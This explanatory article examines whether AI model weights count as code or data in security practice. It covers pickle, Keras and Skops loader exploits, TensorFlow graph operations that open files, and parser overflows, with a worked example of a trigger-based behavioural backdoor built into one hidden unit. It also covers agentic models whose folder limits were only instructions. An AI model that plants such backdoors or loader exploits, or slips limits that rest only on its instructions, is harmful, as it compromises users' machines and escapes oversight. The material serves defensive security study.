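# Should Model Weights Be Treated as Code or as Data in Security Practice?

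## What is in a model file, and what separates code from data?

Developers distribute a trained AI model as a set of files. Nearly all the bytes in those files are weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Weights contain no instructions in the ordinary sense, but they determine what the program that loads them outputs for a given input. Security practice has separate routines for code and data, and weights fit neither well.

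Many people now download models from strangers. Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing models, hosts over 2.1 million of them, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who downloads a model has to decide whether to scan it, read it, ask for a signature on it or run it in isolation. Lawyers and standards bodies face similar choices.

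### One model, file by file

Kimi K2.7 Code is a language model for programming work from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which lets anyone download it. The file list in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* runs to 87 files and 595 GB. Leaving out the licence, the documentation and the pictures, it breaks down like this:

| Files | Size | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 64 weight shards | about 595 GB | numbers, each shard with a short descriptive header |
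| Shard index | 23.6 MB | a list of which numbers sit in which shard |
| Four configuration files | about 11 kB | named settings |
| Tokenizer table | 2.8 MB | a list of text fragments and their numbers |
| Chat template | 2.39 kB | a small program in a template language |
| Nine Python scripts | about 208 kB | ordinary programs |

The shards are pieces of one very large collection of numbers, which Moonshot AI split for easier handling. They use safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed for weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of such a file give the length N of the header, and the next N bytes hold the header in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. The rest of the file holds tensors, which are grids of numbers. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where its bytes begin and end. PyTorch's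 *Safetensors* describes the format as having "no executable content".

Hugging Face's *Safetensors* describes the safetensors format, which was invented as a safe alternative to pickle, Python's built-in way of saving program objects to disk. Digregorio and colleagues call pickle a "code-based" format because it stores program objects directly, and they use "data-based" for formats that describe a model declaratively. They also distinguish self-contained files, which hold everything a program needs to restore the model, from files that hold only the weights or only the settings. A safetensors shard holds only weights, so something else has to supply the architecture, the fixed sequence of mathematical operations that combines the weights with the input.

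Part of that comes from the configuration, without which the shards are close to meaningless. Moonshot AI's configuration file for Kimi K2.6, the predecessor with the same architecture, is 192 lines of JSON. It sets the number of layers (61), the width of the main internal vectors (7,168 numbers) and the size of the vocabulary (163,840 entries). It also records how to turn stored bytes back into weights. Most weights are stored as 4-bit whole numbers in groups of 32. In schemes of this kind, each group shares a scaling factor, so a stored 5 with a scale of 0.02 stands for 0.10.

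Two details in this file don't quite fit the description "settings". It contains text patterns, such as "re:.*self_attn.*", that specify which layers the software should leave out of the 4-bit scheme. Each pattern is a tiny program for a pattern matcher. The file also contains an entry named "auto_map", which selects a program to run by naming the Python classes that the loading software should use to build the model.

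The tokenizer turns text into numbers by cutting it into fragments, or tokens, and looking up each one in a table. Moonshot AI ships the table with a Python script that applies it. Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers, converted the tokenizer for testing tools that cannot enable code from a model's repository. Its *Kimi-K2.6 fast tokenizer (no custom code)* repackages the same 163,584 ordinary entries and 256 special ones in a standard format that needs no script from the repository. Baseten reports identical output on the samples it checked. Language models don't require a custom tokenizer script, so the publisher chose whether to ship this part of the model as a program or as a table.

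The chat template formats a conversation as a single text, in the layout the developer used to train the model, with markers for who is speaking. Templates are written in Jinja, which allows "Python-like code and syntax", according to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*. They can loop over messages and branch on conditions. The K2.6 template, 112 lines long, searches backwards for the last reply in which the model did not call a tool, then blanks out the model's reasoning up to that point unless a setting preserves it. A few lines of the template therefore control how much of its own earlier reasoning the model receives as input. Hugging Face also warns that stray whitespace that was absent in training can harm performance.

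The Python scripts are undisputedly code. Moonshot AI copied two of K2.6's scripts from another developer, DeepSeek, including the one that defines most of the arithmetic. The loading instructions in Moonshot AI's repository for K2.7 Code turn on an option named "trust_remote_code", which makes the loading library run the repository's scripts on the user's machine. The scripts make up roughly one part in three million of the download.

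ONNX, an exchange format that Digregorio and colleagues describe, stores the architecture in the model file as a graph of predefined operations, so the model ships without Python code. Many inference engines include their own implementations of common architectures and need only the settings and weights. The same sequence of operations can therefore be in a script, a stored graph or software the user already has.

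### What the inference engine does with the weights

An inference engine is the software that reads a model's architecture and weights and computes outputs, mostly by multiplying and adding. Moonshot AI recommends the engines vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers for K2.7 Code.

Take a network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output, and feed it the numbers 2 and 1. The weights of unit A are 0.5 and −0.3, and those of unit B are 0.1 and 0.4:

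- A = 0.5 × 2 + (−0.3) × 1 = 0.7
- B = 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6

The engine applies a simple fixed function between layers. In this example, the function replaces any negative result with zero, which changes nothing yet because both results are positive. The output unit has the weights 3 and −2, so the result is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.9. Suppose the surrounding program treats a positive result as "allow" and a negative one as "refuse", so it allows this input.

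Changing one weight, the −0.3 in unit A, to −1.3 makes A equal −0.3. The fixed function turns that into zero, and the output is −1.2, so the program now refuses the same input. No instruction has changed, and the engine has performed the same multiplications in the same order.

K2.7 Code works the same way on a much larger scale. It has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to process any one token. In all but one of its 61 layers, a learned scoring step picks 8 out of 384 blocks of weights for the current token, so the weights also influence which other weights the engine uses. At the end, the engine has a score for every entry in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, all models of this family continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not the developer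 trained them for conversation.

Two Moonshot AI releases give a rough idea of how much new weights alone can change a model's performance. K2.7 Code has the same architecture as K2.6, and Moonshot AI tells users they can reuse their K2.6 deployment method directly. On the company's in-house coding benchmark, K2.6 scored 50.9 and K2.7 Code scored 62.0. The benchmark isn't independent, and some of the gain may come from settings or prompt format, but the obvious main cause is further training, which changes the weights.

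The numbers can also change without changing the behaviour. Swapping units A and B in the example, along with their output weights, makes the sum −2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7, which is still 0.9. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general property of neural networks, since many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A byte-by-byte comparison of two model files is therefore a poor guide to how differently the models behave.

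### Three meanings of "code"

Almost all modern computers are stored-program machines, which keep programs and the data those programs use in the same memory, as the same kind of bytes. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, the byte 195 means "return from a function" when the processor fetches it as an instruction. The same byte can also represent the number 195 or the brightness of a dot in a photograph.

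Attackers exploited this for decades. A typical attack sent a program more input than it had room for, hid machine instructions in the input, and overwrote an address so that the processor jumped to them. Processor makers responded with a way to mark regions of memory as non-executable. If the processor is about to fetch an instruction from a marked region, it stops with an error. In the narrowest sense, then, "code" means machine instructions that the processor executes directly. Weights are clearly data by this standard, because an inference engine can keep all 595 GB in non-executable memory and still work normally.

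A Python script passes the same test, however. The processor executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script and carries out its instructions, so the script itself can stay in non-executable memory. Marking memory as non-executable therefore doesn't stop a script from deleting files. For this reason, security engineers use a wider definition, in which code is whatever an interpreter turns into actions. The nine scripts in Kimi's repository are code by this definition. So is the chat template, and arguably the text patterns in the configuration file.

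Weights are harder to place here. An inference engine does read them and act accordingly, but a payroll program also reads a tax rate and multiplies by it, and nobody calls the tax rate code. (Whether a network computes in the way a program does is a question of its own.)

In its broadest sense, "code" means anything that determines behaviour, which includes weights. Han and colleagues write a model as f(θ; x), where θ stands for the weights and x for the input. Both are numbers used in the same calculation, but x changes with every request, while θ stays fixed and determines which function the user gets. But this definition is so broad that it also includes a firewall's list of blocked addresses and a shop's price list. Han and colleagues also suggest viewing trained weights as a "new data modality", because researchers now train models on collections of other models' weights. Moonshot AI's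 usage is also inconsistent. It lists "the code repository and the model weights" of K2.7 Code separately, but in its *Kimi K3 License* (2026), "software" covers weights, configuration files and code.

For security work, it often helps more to ask what a file's author can make the machine do. Someone who writes a Python script can have it read the user's documents and open network connections, unless something outside the script prevents it. Someone who writes a chat template can do much less. The template can rearrange text, and Hugging Face documents two functions it can call, one to raise an error and one to get the current date and time. Someone who produces a set of weights can only change the numbers that a fixed calculation outputs.

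That last limit is weaker than it looks, because K2.7 Code is an agentic model. Surrounding software treats some of its output as commands, runs them, and feeds back the results. The numbers it outputs therefore include requests to edit a file or start a program, and what the weights can affect depends on which commands the software allows.

### What each label sets off

The label matters because it affects how organisations handle a file. If they treat it as code, a second engineer usually reviews each change before it goes in. The release team adds a cryptographic signature to the finished product, which proves who issued it and that it has not changed since. Someone tracks known flaws and sends out patches. Code from an untrusted source runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

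Data is usually treated differently from code. The receiving program validates it, checking for instance that a date field holds a date and that a stated length matches the actual length. Administrators control who may read or alter it and keep backups. These are tendencies more than rules, and many organisations sign important datasets or run code that nobody has read.

Some of these habits work better than others on Kimi's files. A competent reviewer could read 208 kB of Python in days, but nobody can usefully read a trillion weights. A loader can check that every tensor in a shard lies inside the file and has the stated shape, but a shard that passes may still belong to a model that gives harmful answers. Backups and access controls work on weights as they do on any large file. Patching works only partly, because a developer can publish new weights but cannot locate the fault in the old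 ones as they could a faulty line of code.

Which security practices are worth the effort depends on the attack. In a loader exploit, opening or parsing a model file runs the attacker's code or corrupts the loading program's memory. The attack can succeed before the model processes any input, even if the file's weights are sound.

A behavioural backdoor is a hidden rule in the learned function that changes the model's output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The file opens normally and the engine does only its usual arithmetic, so the harm comes from the model's output.

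Converting a model from pickle to safetensors prevents the best-known kind of loader exploit, but it does not remove a behavioural backdoor, because the new file stores the same weights.

Theft of weights is a separate question. Copying a company's unreleased model doesn't alter the file or attack anyone who runs it, and the company would want to keep the file confidential whether it classified the weights as code or data.

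## Are weights a program?

The best-known argument that weights are code comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former head of self-driving software at Tesla. *Software 2.0* (2017) compares training a neural network to compiling a program. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary that a machine runs. For Karpathy, the source code is the training dataset plus a rough architecture, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary", meaning the finished weights. Programmers change the program by editing the dataset. If a network fails on a rare kind of image, they add labelled examples of it and train again.

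Karpathy's comparison of training to compiling describes how developers work well, but it is a weaker argument about what weights are. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, so an engineer who distrusts the binary can read the source instead. A set of labelled photographs doesn't specify how to label any other photograph. Training determines that, and Karpathy concedes that it's very hard to tell how the resulting networks work. He also reports that coding directly in weights is "kind of hard (I tried)". Showing that weights can hold a program in the ordinary sense requires someone to put one into them.

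### A rule in one hidden unit

A single unit in a neural network can encode a small rule. For example, a network might give each file a malicious score and a benign score, then output the label with the higher score. Three of its internal features, t1, t2 and t3, each equal 1 if the file has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. A hidden unit h adds them up, subtracts 2, and applies ReLU, a fixed function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

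The sum is −2 when none of the features are present, −1 when one is, and 0 when two are, so h is 0 in each case. The sum reaches 1 only when all three are present, and then h is 1. If the connection from h to the benign score has a weight of 10, a file with all three features that would have scored 4 for malicious and 1 for benign instead scores 4 for malicious and 11 for benign, and the network classifies it as benign.

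| In the weights | As an if-statement |
|---|---|
| h = ReLU(t1 + t2 + t3 − 2) | if t1 == 1 and t2 == 1 and t3 == 1: |
| benign = benign + 10 × h | benign = benign + 10 |

The two columns match for all eight combinations of zeros and ones. An attacker could use a rule like this as a behavioural backdoor, with the three features as its trigger.

The unit behaves like an if-statement only when the features are exactly 0 or 1, and in trained networks they usually take values in between. If all three equal 0.8, then h is 0.4, the benign score is 5, and the file still passes. If they all equal 0.7, the benign score is only 2 and the network flags the file. The network passes the file once the three features add up to more than 2.3, so the unit works as a threshold on their sum. The engine also multiplies h by 10 and adds the result for every file, usually adding zero, whereas a conventional program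 would branch and skip the addition when the condition is false.

### Compiling readable programs into weights

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a compiler that turns whole programs into weights. Its output is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers that do arithmetic at each position separately. The source language, RASP, has one kind of instruction for each. This RASP program calculates, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

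```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks at the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then converts each operation into a ready-made block of one of the two layer types, arranges the blocks into layers, and writes out the weights. The finished model keeps 14 numbers for each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs, so an engineer can tell where each variable is stored.

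Some logic is awkward to write this way. An attention layer can test whether two conditions both hold the same way as the hidden unit above, since their scores add up to 2 only where both are met. "Or" is harder, because positions that meet both conditions score 2 and crowd out those that meet only one. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, a single attention head cannot avoid this, so the programmer has to restructure the program.

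Tracr also relies on a fixed vocabulary, a maximum input length and blocks that people designed by hand. RASP programs give definite answers, whereas a language model outputs probabilities, and Lindner and colleagues think that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way. Their work shows that some weights are literally programs with matching source code. It doesn't show whether ordinary training produces anything similar, and one of their experiments suggests caution. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, to compress a compiled sorting model into fewer internal dimensions. Although training started from a known program, the more compact model encoded where each number should go in a different way, so its intermediate results no longer matched the original's, even though it still sorted almost perfectly.

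### Weights as a processor

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) construct a transformer whose weights act as the processor and whose input contains the program. The input, which they compare to a punchcard, has regions for commands and memory, and a scratchpad for work in progress.

The simplest version of this computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses (a, b and c). It subtracts the number stored at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it moves on to the next instruction. Sequences of SUBLEQ instructions can express any computer program, given unlimited memory. One pass through a nine-layer transformer carries out one instruction. The transformer copies the current instruction to the scratchpad, fetches the two numbers, subtracts,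 writes the result back, and updates the record of which instruction comes next. A loop outside the transformer feeds the output back in as the next input.

The jump needs a test for "zero or less", which ReLU can compute. For a whole number m, the expression 1 − ReLU(m) + ReLU(m − 1) equals 1 if m is zero or negative and 0 if m is positive. For example, m = 3 gives 1 − 3 + 2 = 0.

All this assumes hand-set weights, an input in exactly the right layout, and the outside loop. Without the loop, the transformer would have to grow with the length of the program. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a plain 23-layer ReLU network inside a loop, so attention isn't essential.

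This computer's weights stay the same whichever program it runs, so the obvious candidate for "code" is the input. *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (Trencseni, 2025) summarises a talk in which Karpathy calls weights Software 2.0 and treats English prompts as the source code of a later category, "Software 3.0". The two ideas are compatible because weights can contain fixed rules and also follow instructions in the input.

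### Written networks and trained networks

Writing weights directly has become easier since Karpathy tried it, at least for language models. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a working game-playing network in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra's network for a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, has 20,486 weights, of which 815 are nonzero. Many of those 815 are in the hundreds, so the units they feed switch fully on or off, much like h with clean inputs.

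Goworek and colleagues then asked two language models, separately, to translate the network back into Python by analysing its weights without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, and both showed that the network tracks the ball and has no rule about the bricks. This is very strong evidence that this particular set of weights is a program.

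Networks produced by ordinary training look different. A Breakout network trained by trial and error has almost no zeros, and its typical weight is about 0.08, compared with 10 in Astra's. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole. They also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task nobody knows how to reduce to a few simple rules. Its attempts averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%. They did the whole study in three days and ran most tests only a few times, but the gap on digits is large.

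Two other papers from the same month support the same conclusion. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. Claude found real patterns in the last layer but gave them the wrong class names when Ahmed changed the order of the output labels, apparently because it remembered the usual order from a public dataset. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that leading models could read small networks and write working control policies but could not yet repair language models by editing their weights.

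None of this rules out that trained weights contain a program nobody can read yet. But at present, calling the weights people download a "program" is mostly a claim about what they do, with no readable program text to support it.

### What arithmetic alone cannot do

*Software 2.0* also contains some of the best support for the view that weights are not a program. Karpathy points out that a typical network consists roughly of two operations, matrix multiplication and ReLU. Each pass takes the same amount of arithmetic and memory whatever the input, so a network is very unlikely to get stuck in an infinite loop. An ordinary program can run until someone stops it, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will finish. Kimi K2.7 Code selects which blocks of weights to use for each token, but the engine always uses the same number of blocks, so the arithmetic and memory per pass stay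 nearly constant.

The bound applies to a single pass. A language model needs a new pass for every token, so its weights run in a loop, much like the one Giannou and colleagues use. The loop's length depends partly on the output, but the operator can set a maximum that the weights cannot raise.

The more important limit for security is that the engine's arithmetic has no operation for opening a file or a network connection. Even the SUBLEQ computer only rewrites numbers in its own input. An attacker who chose every one of K2.7 Code's trillion weights could make the engine produce any text, but could do nothing else if the engine only returns text. To get past this limit, the attacker would need a bug in the engine, of the kind that has let attackers build accidental computers inside file parsers.

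This is a strong argument about what weights can access, but it doesn't show that they contain no program. A spreadsheet formula that prints "refuse" when a figure exceeds 100 uses a fixed set of functions, finishes quickly and cannot delete a file. The formula is still program logic, and a mistake in it can be expensive.

Another objection is that researchers already treat weights as data. In weight-space learning, the field that Han and colleagues survey, researchers search collections of trained models, predict a model's performance from its weights, and train generators that produce new weights. In some cases, they have also merged two separately trained networks into a working one by reordering the units so that they correspond and then averaging the weights. Ordinary binaries can't be merged this way, because averaging the bytes of two compiled programs would produce garbage.

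But a program can also be treated as data. A compiler, for example, reads one program and writes out another. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues train one network to produce the weights of a second, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a chosen prime. They call weights a "program modality", a term that fits their work as well as "data modality" fits weight-space learning.

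### When software acts on the output

The limit on side effects holds only while no person or program acts on the output. Even the file classifier has consequences if a mail server opens every attachment that the classifier scores as benign, although the server can only open an attachment or leave it closed. Software that runs an agentic model such as K2.7 Code can do much more, because it executes commands from the model's output under its own user account. If a command deletes a folder, the weights helped determine which folder, but whoever set up the account gave the software permission to delete it.

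Python scripts depend on permissions too, since the operating system can refuse to let them read a file. Scripts and weights differ mainly in their defaults. Python comes with functions for using files and networks, whereas an inference engine gives the weights no access to either until someone connects it. Once an agent has an unrestricted command line, most of that difference is gone, and its weights can cause nearly anything a script could do from the same account. Weights are also harder to check beforehand. A reviewer can find a delete command in a script before running it, but a model's commands depend on its input and often on a random choice between likely tokens.

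The Turing Institute experiments show how much these powers depend on the set-up. Astra had no tools when it wrote its game networks. In another test it could read and write files but not run code, and for the translation into Python it could run code as well. The translating models were told to stay in their own folders and off the web, but that instruction was only more input to the model, and no technical barrier enforced it. Goworek and colleagues relied on another agent to verify afterwards that the models had complied. Ahmed took the safer route of switching off the tools, memory and connections to outside services.

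Side effects can also be physical. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a network that steers a real tractor. The weights affect the tractor's direction only because engineers connected the network's output to the steering.

The compiled transformers and the Breakout network are strong evidence that weights can encode program logic. How to handle weights also depends on who produced them, whether anyone can inspect them, and what their output can trigger. If one company runs a set of weights behind a chat window with no tools, and another gives the same weights access to an administrator's command line, the second company needs far stricter precautions.

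## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

A loader exploit runs the attacker's code while the loading software is opening the model's files and rebuilding the model from them, before the inference engine starts running the model. That code has the same permissions as the user's other programs, so it can usually read documents and saved passwords.

### Scripts that come with the model

The most obvious case is a Python script in the model's repository, such as the nine that ship with Kimi K2.7 Code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers include these scripts. A configuration file could completely describe early networks because they used standard layers. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply its code, or every user would have to write their own version.

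When "trust_remote_code" is on, Hugging Face's loading library downloads the repository's Python files and imports those with certain names, such as names beginning with "modeling_". Importing a Python file executes it. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They also found that the loading process can reach about half of the Python files across five model-sharing sites.

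An attacker can copy a popular model, alter one script and upload the result as an improved version. Taking over a trusted developer's account works better, because users are more willing to turn on the option that lets the script run when the model comes from a developer they know.

### Pickle

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python, although in a model most of the file's bytes are numbers. When Python saves a date, for example, the instructions are roughly to fetch the function "date" from the module "datetime" and call it on the stored year, month and day. PyTorch, the framework behind many language models, saves weights the same way, with a function that rebuilds tensors.

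Pickle is unsafe because the file's author chooses which function the interpreter calls. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the interpreter will import it and call it with the arguments in the file. Even if the loading library then rejects the result because it isn't a model, the command has already run. Pickle is designed to call functions this way, so the attacker doesn't need a bug.

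Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%).

### Lambda layers

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets a developer use any Python function as a layer, called a Lambda layer. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by the security company HiddenLayer, explains how Keras saved these layers. Keras stored the function's bytecode, the compact form in which Python runs programs, in the model file. When it loaded the file, Keras decoded the bytecode and ran it. A file in HDF5, a general format for scientific data, could therefore contain a small Python program among its layer settings.

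HiddenLayer found one such file on VirusTotal, a site that checks uploads for malware. Someone had uploaded it on Christmas Day 2022, and its hidden function only printed "INFECTED". Keras has since added a "safe_mode" option, on by default, that stops it from rebuilding functions from stored bytecode.

### Code-based and data-based formats

Digregorio and colleagues classified the saving methods that five popular frameworks recommend. In the table, "whole model" means the file can restore the architecture as well as the weights.

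| Framework and setting | Saved as | Type | Whole model? | Protection against code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode on | JSON | data-based | yes | refuses Lambda bytecode |
| Keras, safe mode off | JSON plus Python code | mixed | yes | none |
| Keras, older format | HDF5 plus Python code | mixed | yes | none |
| Keras, weights only | HDF5 | data-based | no | stores only numbers |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | graph plus numbers | data-based | yes | none |
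| TensorFlow checkpoint | numbers | data-based | no | stores only numbers |
| PyTorch, "weights_only" off | pickle | code-based | usually | none |
| PyTorch, "weights_only" on | pickle | code-based | no | accepts only tensors and simple types |
| scikit-learn, standard | pickle and relatives | code-based | yes | none |
| scikit-learn with Skops | JSON | data-based | yes | user approves unfamiliar types |
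| scikit-learn with ONNX | graph plus numbers | data-based | yes | fixed set of operations |
| XGBoost, standard | JSON | data-based | yes | saves no executable code |
| XGBoost with training settings | pickle | code-based | yes | none |

The "type" column does not reliably predict the last column. SavedModel is data-based but has no protection, while PyTorch's restricted mode still uses pickle but blocks most of what makes it dangerous. The methods that store only weights look safest, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user must then get the architecture code elsewhere, possibly from the same untrusted source.

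### When a JSON file names a function

Digregorio and colleagues then looked for flaws in Keras's safe mode and Skops, the two methods that restore the whole model and are presented as secure. Hugging Face introduced Skops as a safer way to share scikit-learn models. Both methods describe the model in JSON. The researchers read the source code of the two libraries and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

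A Keras configuration lists a Python module and a class for each layer. The loader imports the module, looks up the class and builds the layer. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a configuration that listed a standard Python function for starting other programs. Keras accepted the function as a layer and called it during loading, using arguments from the part of the file that describes how the layers connect. Keras 3.9 fixed this flaw, now CVE-2025-1550, by limiting the lookup to an approved list of modules, mostly Keras's own.

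They bypassed that fix using Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of storing bytecode, and one of Keras's internal functions changes global settings. Their model called that function to switch safe mode off, then called Keras's loading function without the protection. They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for older HDF5 files and gave no warning, so any bytecode in those files still ran.

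Skops lists the types in a model that it doesn't trust by default and asks the user to approve them. In one flaw, Skops checked a function's full name but ignored the first part when fetching the function, so the user might see what looked like a scikit-learn function while Skops fetched one from another Python module. In another, Skops checked an object's type but not which of its attributes the file requested, so a file could start from a harmless object and reach powerful built-in Python functions. A third flaw was in a tool that writes documentation for models. If a file wasn't a ZIP archive, the tool opened it with joblib, a relative of pickle, whatever the file's extension.

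Developers have fixed all six flaws, but many users update slowly. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out, users downloaded version 2.15.0, released in 2023, about 1.1 million times.

A JSON parser can safely read the JSON in these attacks, but the loader can then use it in a dangerous way. Suppose a configuration contains the entry "layer": "dense". One loader compares "dense" with a fixed list of 20 layer types and rejects anything else. Another treats the word as the name of a Python function, fetches it and calls it. The same bytes are data for the first loader and code for the second, because the second lets the file's author string together any functions installed on the user's machine, which is very close to what pickle does.

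During one of the disclosures, Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "models are code". The six flaws don't quite establish that for every format. Digregorio and colleagues didn't attack ONNX or the standard XGBoost format, which both restrict what a file can specify, and they didn't test safetensors. Their evidence does show that choosing JSON over pickle adds little security if the loader will still look up almost any name.

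### What users believe

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners without telling them the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running four short loading scripts, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

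| Script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, "weights_only" off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, "weights_only" on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort are statistically significant. Four of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

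The sample is small, and Digregorio and colleagues recruited it through social media and direct contact. It's also reasonable to feel safer with safe mode on, since it blocks Lambda bytecode. The PyTorch answers are more worrying, because 25 of the 53 people didn't list code execution as a concern even though the script loads an unrestricted pickle with "weights_only" off. Many people seem to have reacted more to the word "safe" than to how each format works.

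### Graphs that can open files

SavedModel, the native format of Google's machine learning framework TensorFlow, stores a model as a graph of operations. It can't hold Python code, but some of the operations can read and write files. HiddenLayer built one model that read a file from the disk and returned its contents as the output, and another that wrote a file of HiddenLayer's choosing and then returned an ordinary result. If an attacker can use such a model to overwrite a script, the attacker's code will run when the machine next runs that script. TensorFlow's security notes, which HiddenLayer quotes, describe models as "programs that TensorFlow executes" and warn that they may use the network and start other processes.

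Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched for such operations systematically. They identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model and used language models to sort them by what they can do. The functions had five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. The researchers combined 20 of the functions into four demonstration attacks, which they call TensorAbuse, that leak a file, expose the machine's IP address, run arbitrary code and open a command shell. None of the scanners they tried detected any of the attacks.

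These attacks aren't strictly loader exploits, because the operations run when the user runs the model. The argument that an inference engine's arithmetic can't open a file holds only for engines whose operations are all arithmetic, and TensorFlow has many that aren't. Someone who writes a SavedModel graph can therefore do much more than someone who can change only the weights inside it.

### Loaders that expect only numbers

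A format that holds only numbers can still be dangerous if the loader has a memory bug. Many loaders are written in C or C++, which let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved.

Suppose the header of a model file describes a tensor with 1,073,741,825 entries of 4 bytes each, or 4,294,967,300 bytes in total. A 32-bit counter reaches only 4,294,967,295 before it starts again from zero, so a loader that calculates the size with one gets 4. If the loader doesn't check for this error, it reserves 4 bytes, copies in far more and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker can sometimes use this overflow to run their own code.

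GGUF is a popular format for running language models on personal computers. It packs weights, settings and the tokenizer into one file and gives the file's author no way to call functions. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rated it as having no known vulnerability to code injection. But memory bugs are a separate problem, and in early 2024 Cisco's Talos group reported several overflows in llama.cpp, the main program that reads GGUF files.

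*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a newer test that ran a GGUF parser more than 12 million times in 24 hours, changing the input files automatically. The test detected no memory errors, and no malformed file got past the parser's checks. The paper warns that a day of testing covers only some of the possible inputs, so the result is encouraging but does not prove the parser is safe.

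PyTorch's "weights_only" mode is supposed to accept only tensors and simple types, and to block the imports that make pickle dangerous. CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1, let a crafted file run commands anyway, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a later bug, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a crafted file corrupt memory in this mode and potentially run code. *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747*, from the security company Positive Technologies, attributes the bug to poor checks on pickle instructions and storage sizes.

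It's unclear whether anyone has exploited the memory bug. Positive Technologies calls it "fully weaponized", but the assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to the official record in January 2026 lists no exploitation. The restricted mode is still far better than the unrestricted one, because an update can remove a bug, while a pickle loaded without restrictions will always run the function its author chose.

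### How often attackers use these methods

For more than three months, Zhao and colleagues ran their detection system on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some of the files gave an attacker remote control of the machine or stole passwords from browsers.

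Digregorio and colleagues cite much larger figures from the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These figures are a poor estimate of how many models are malicious, because they include merely suspicious features, and Digregorio and colleagues got the same kind of warning for a Lambda layer that did nothing.

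The best recent count of malicious models comes from Ali and Case (2026), *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They loaded and ran models while recording the system calls each one made. Of 105,000 models that users uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. By 19 August, they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

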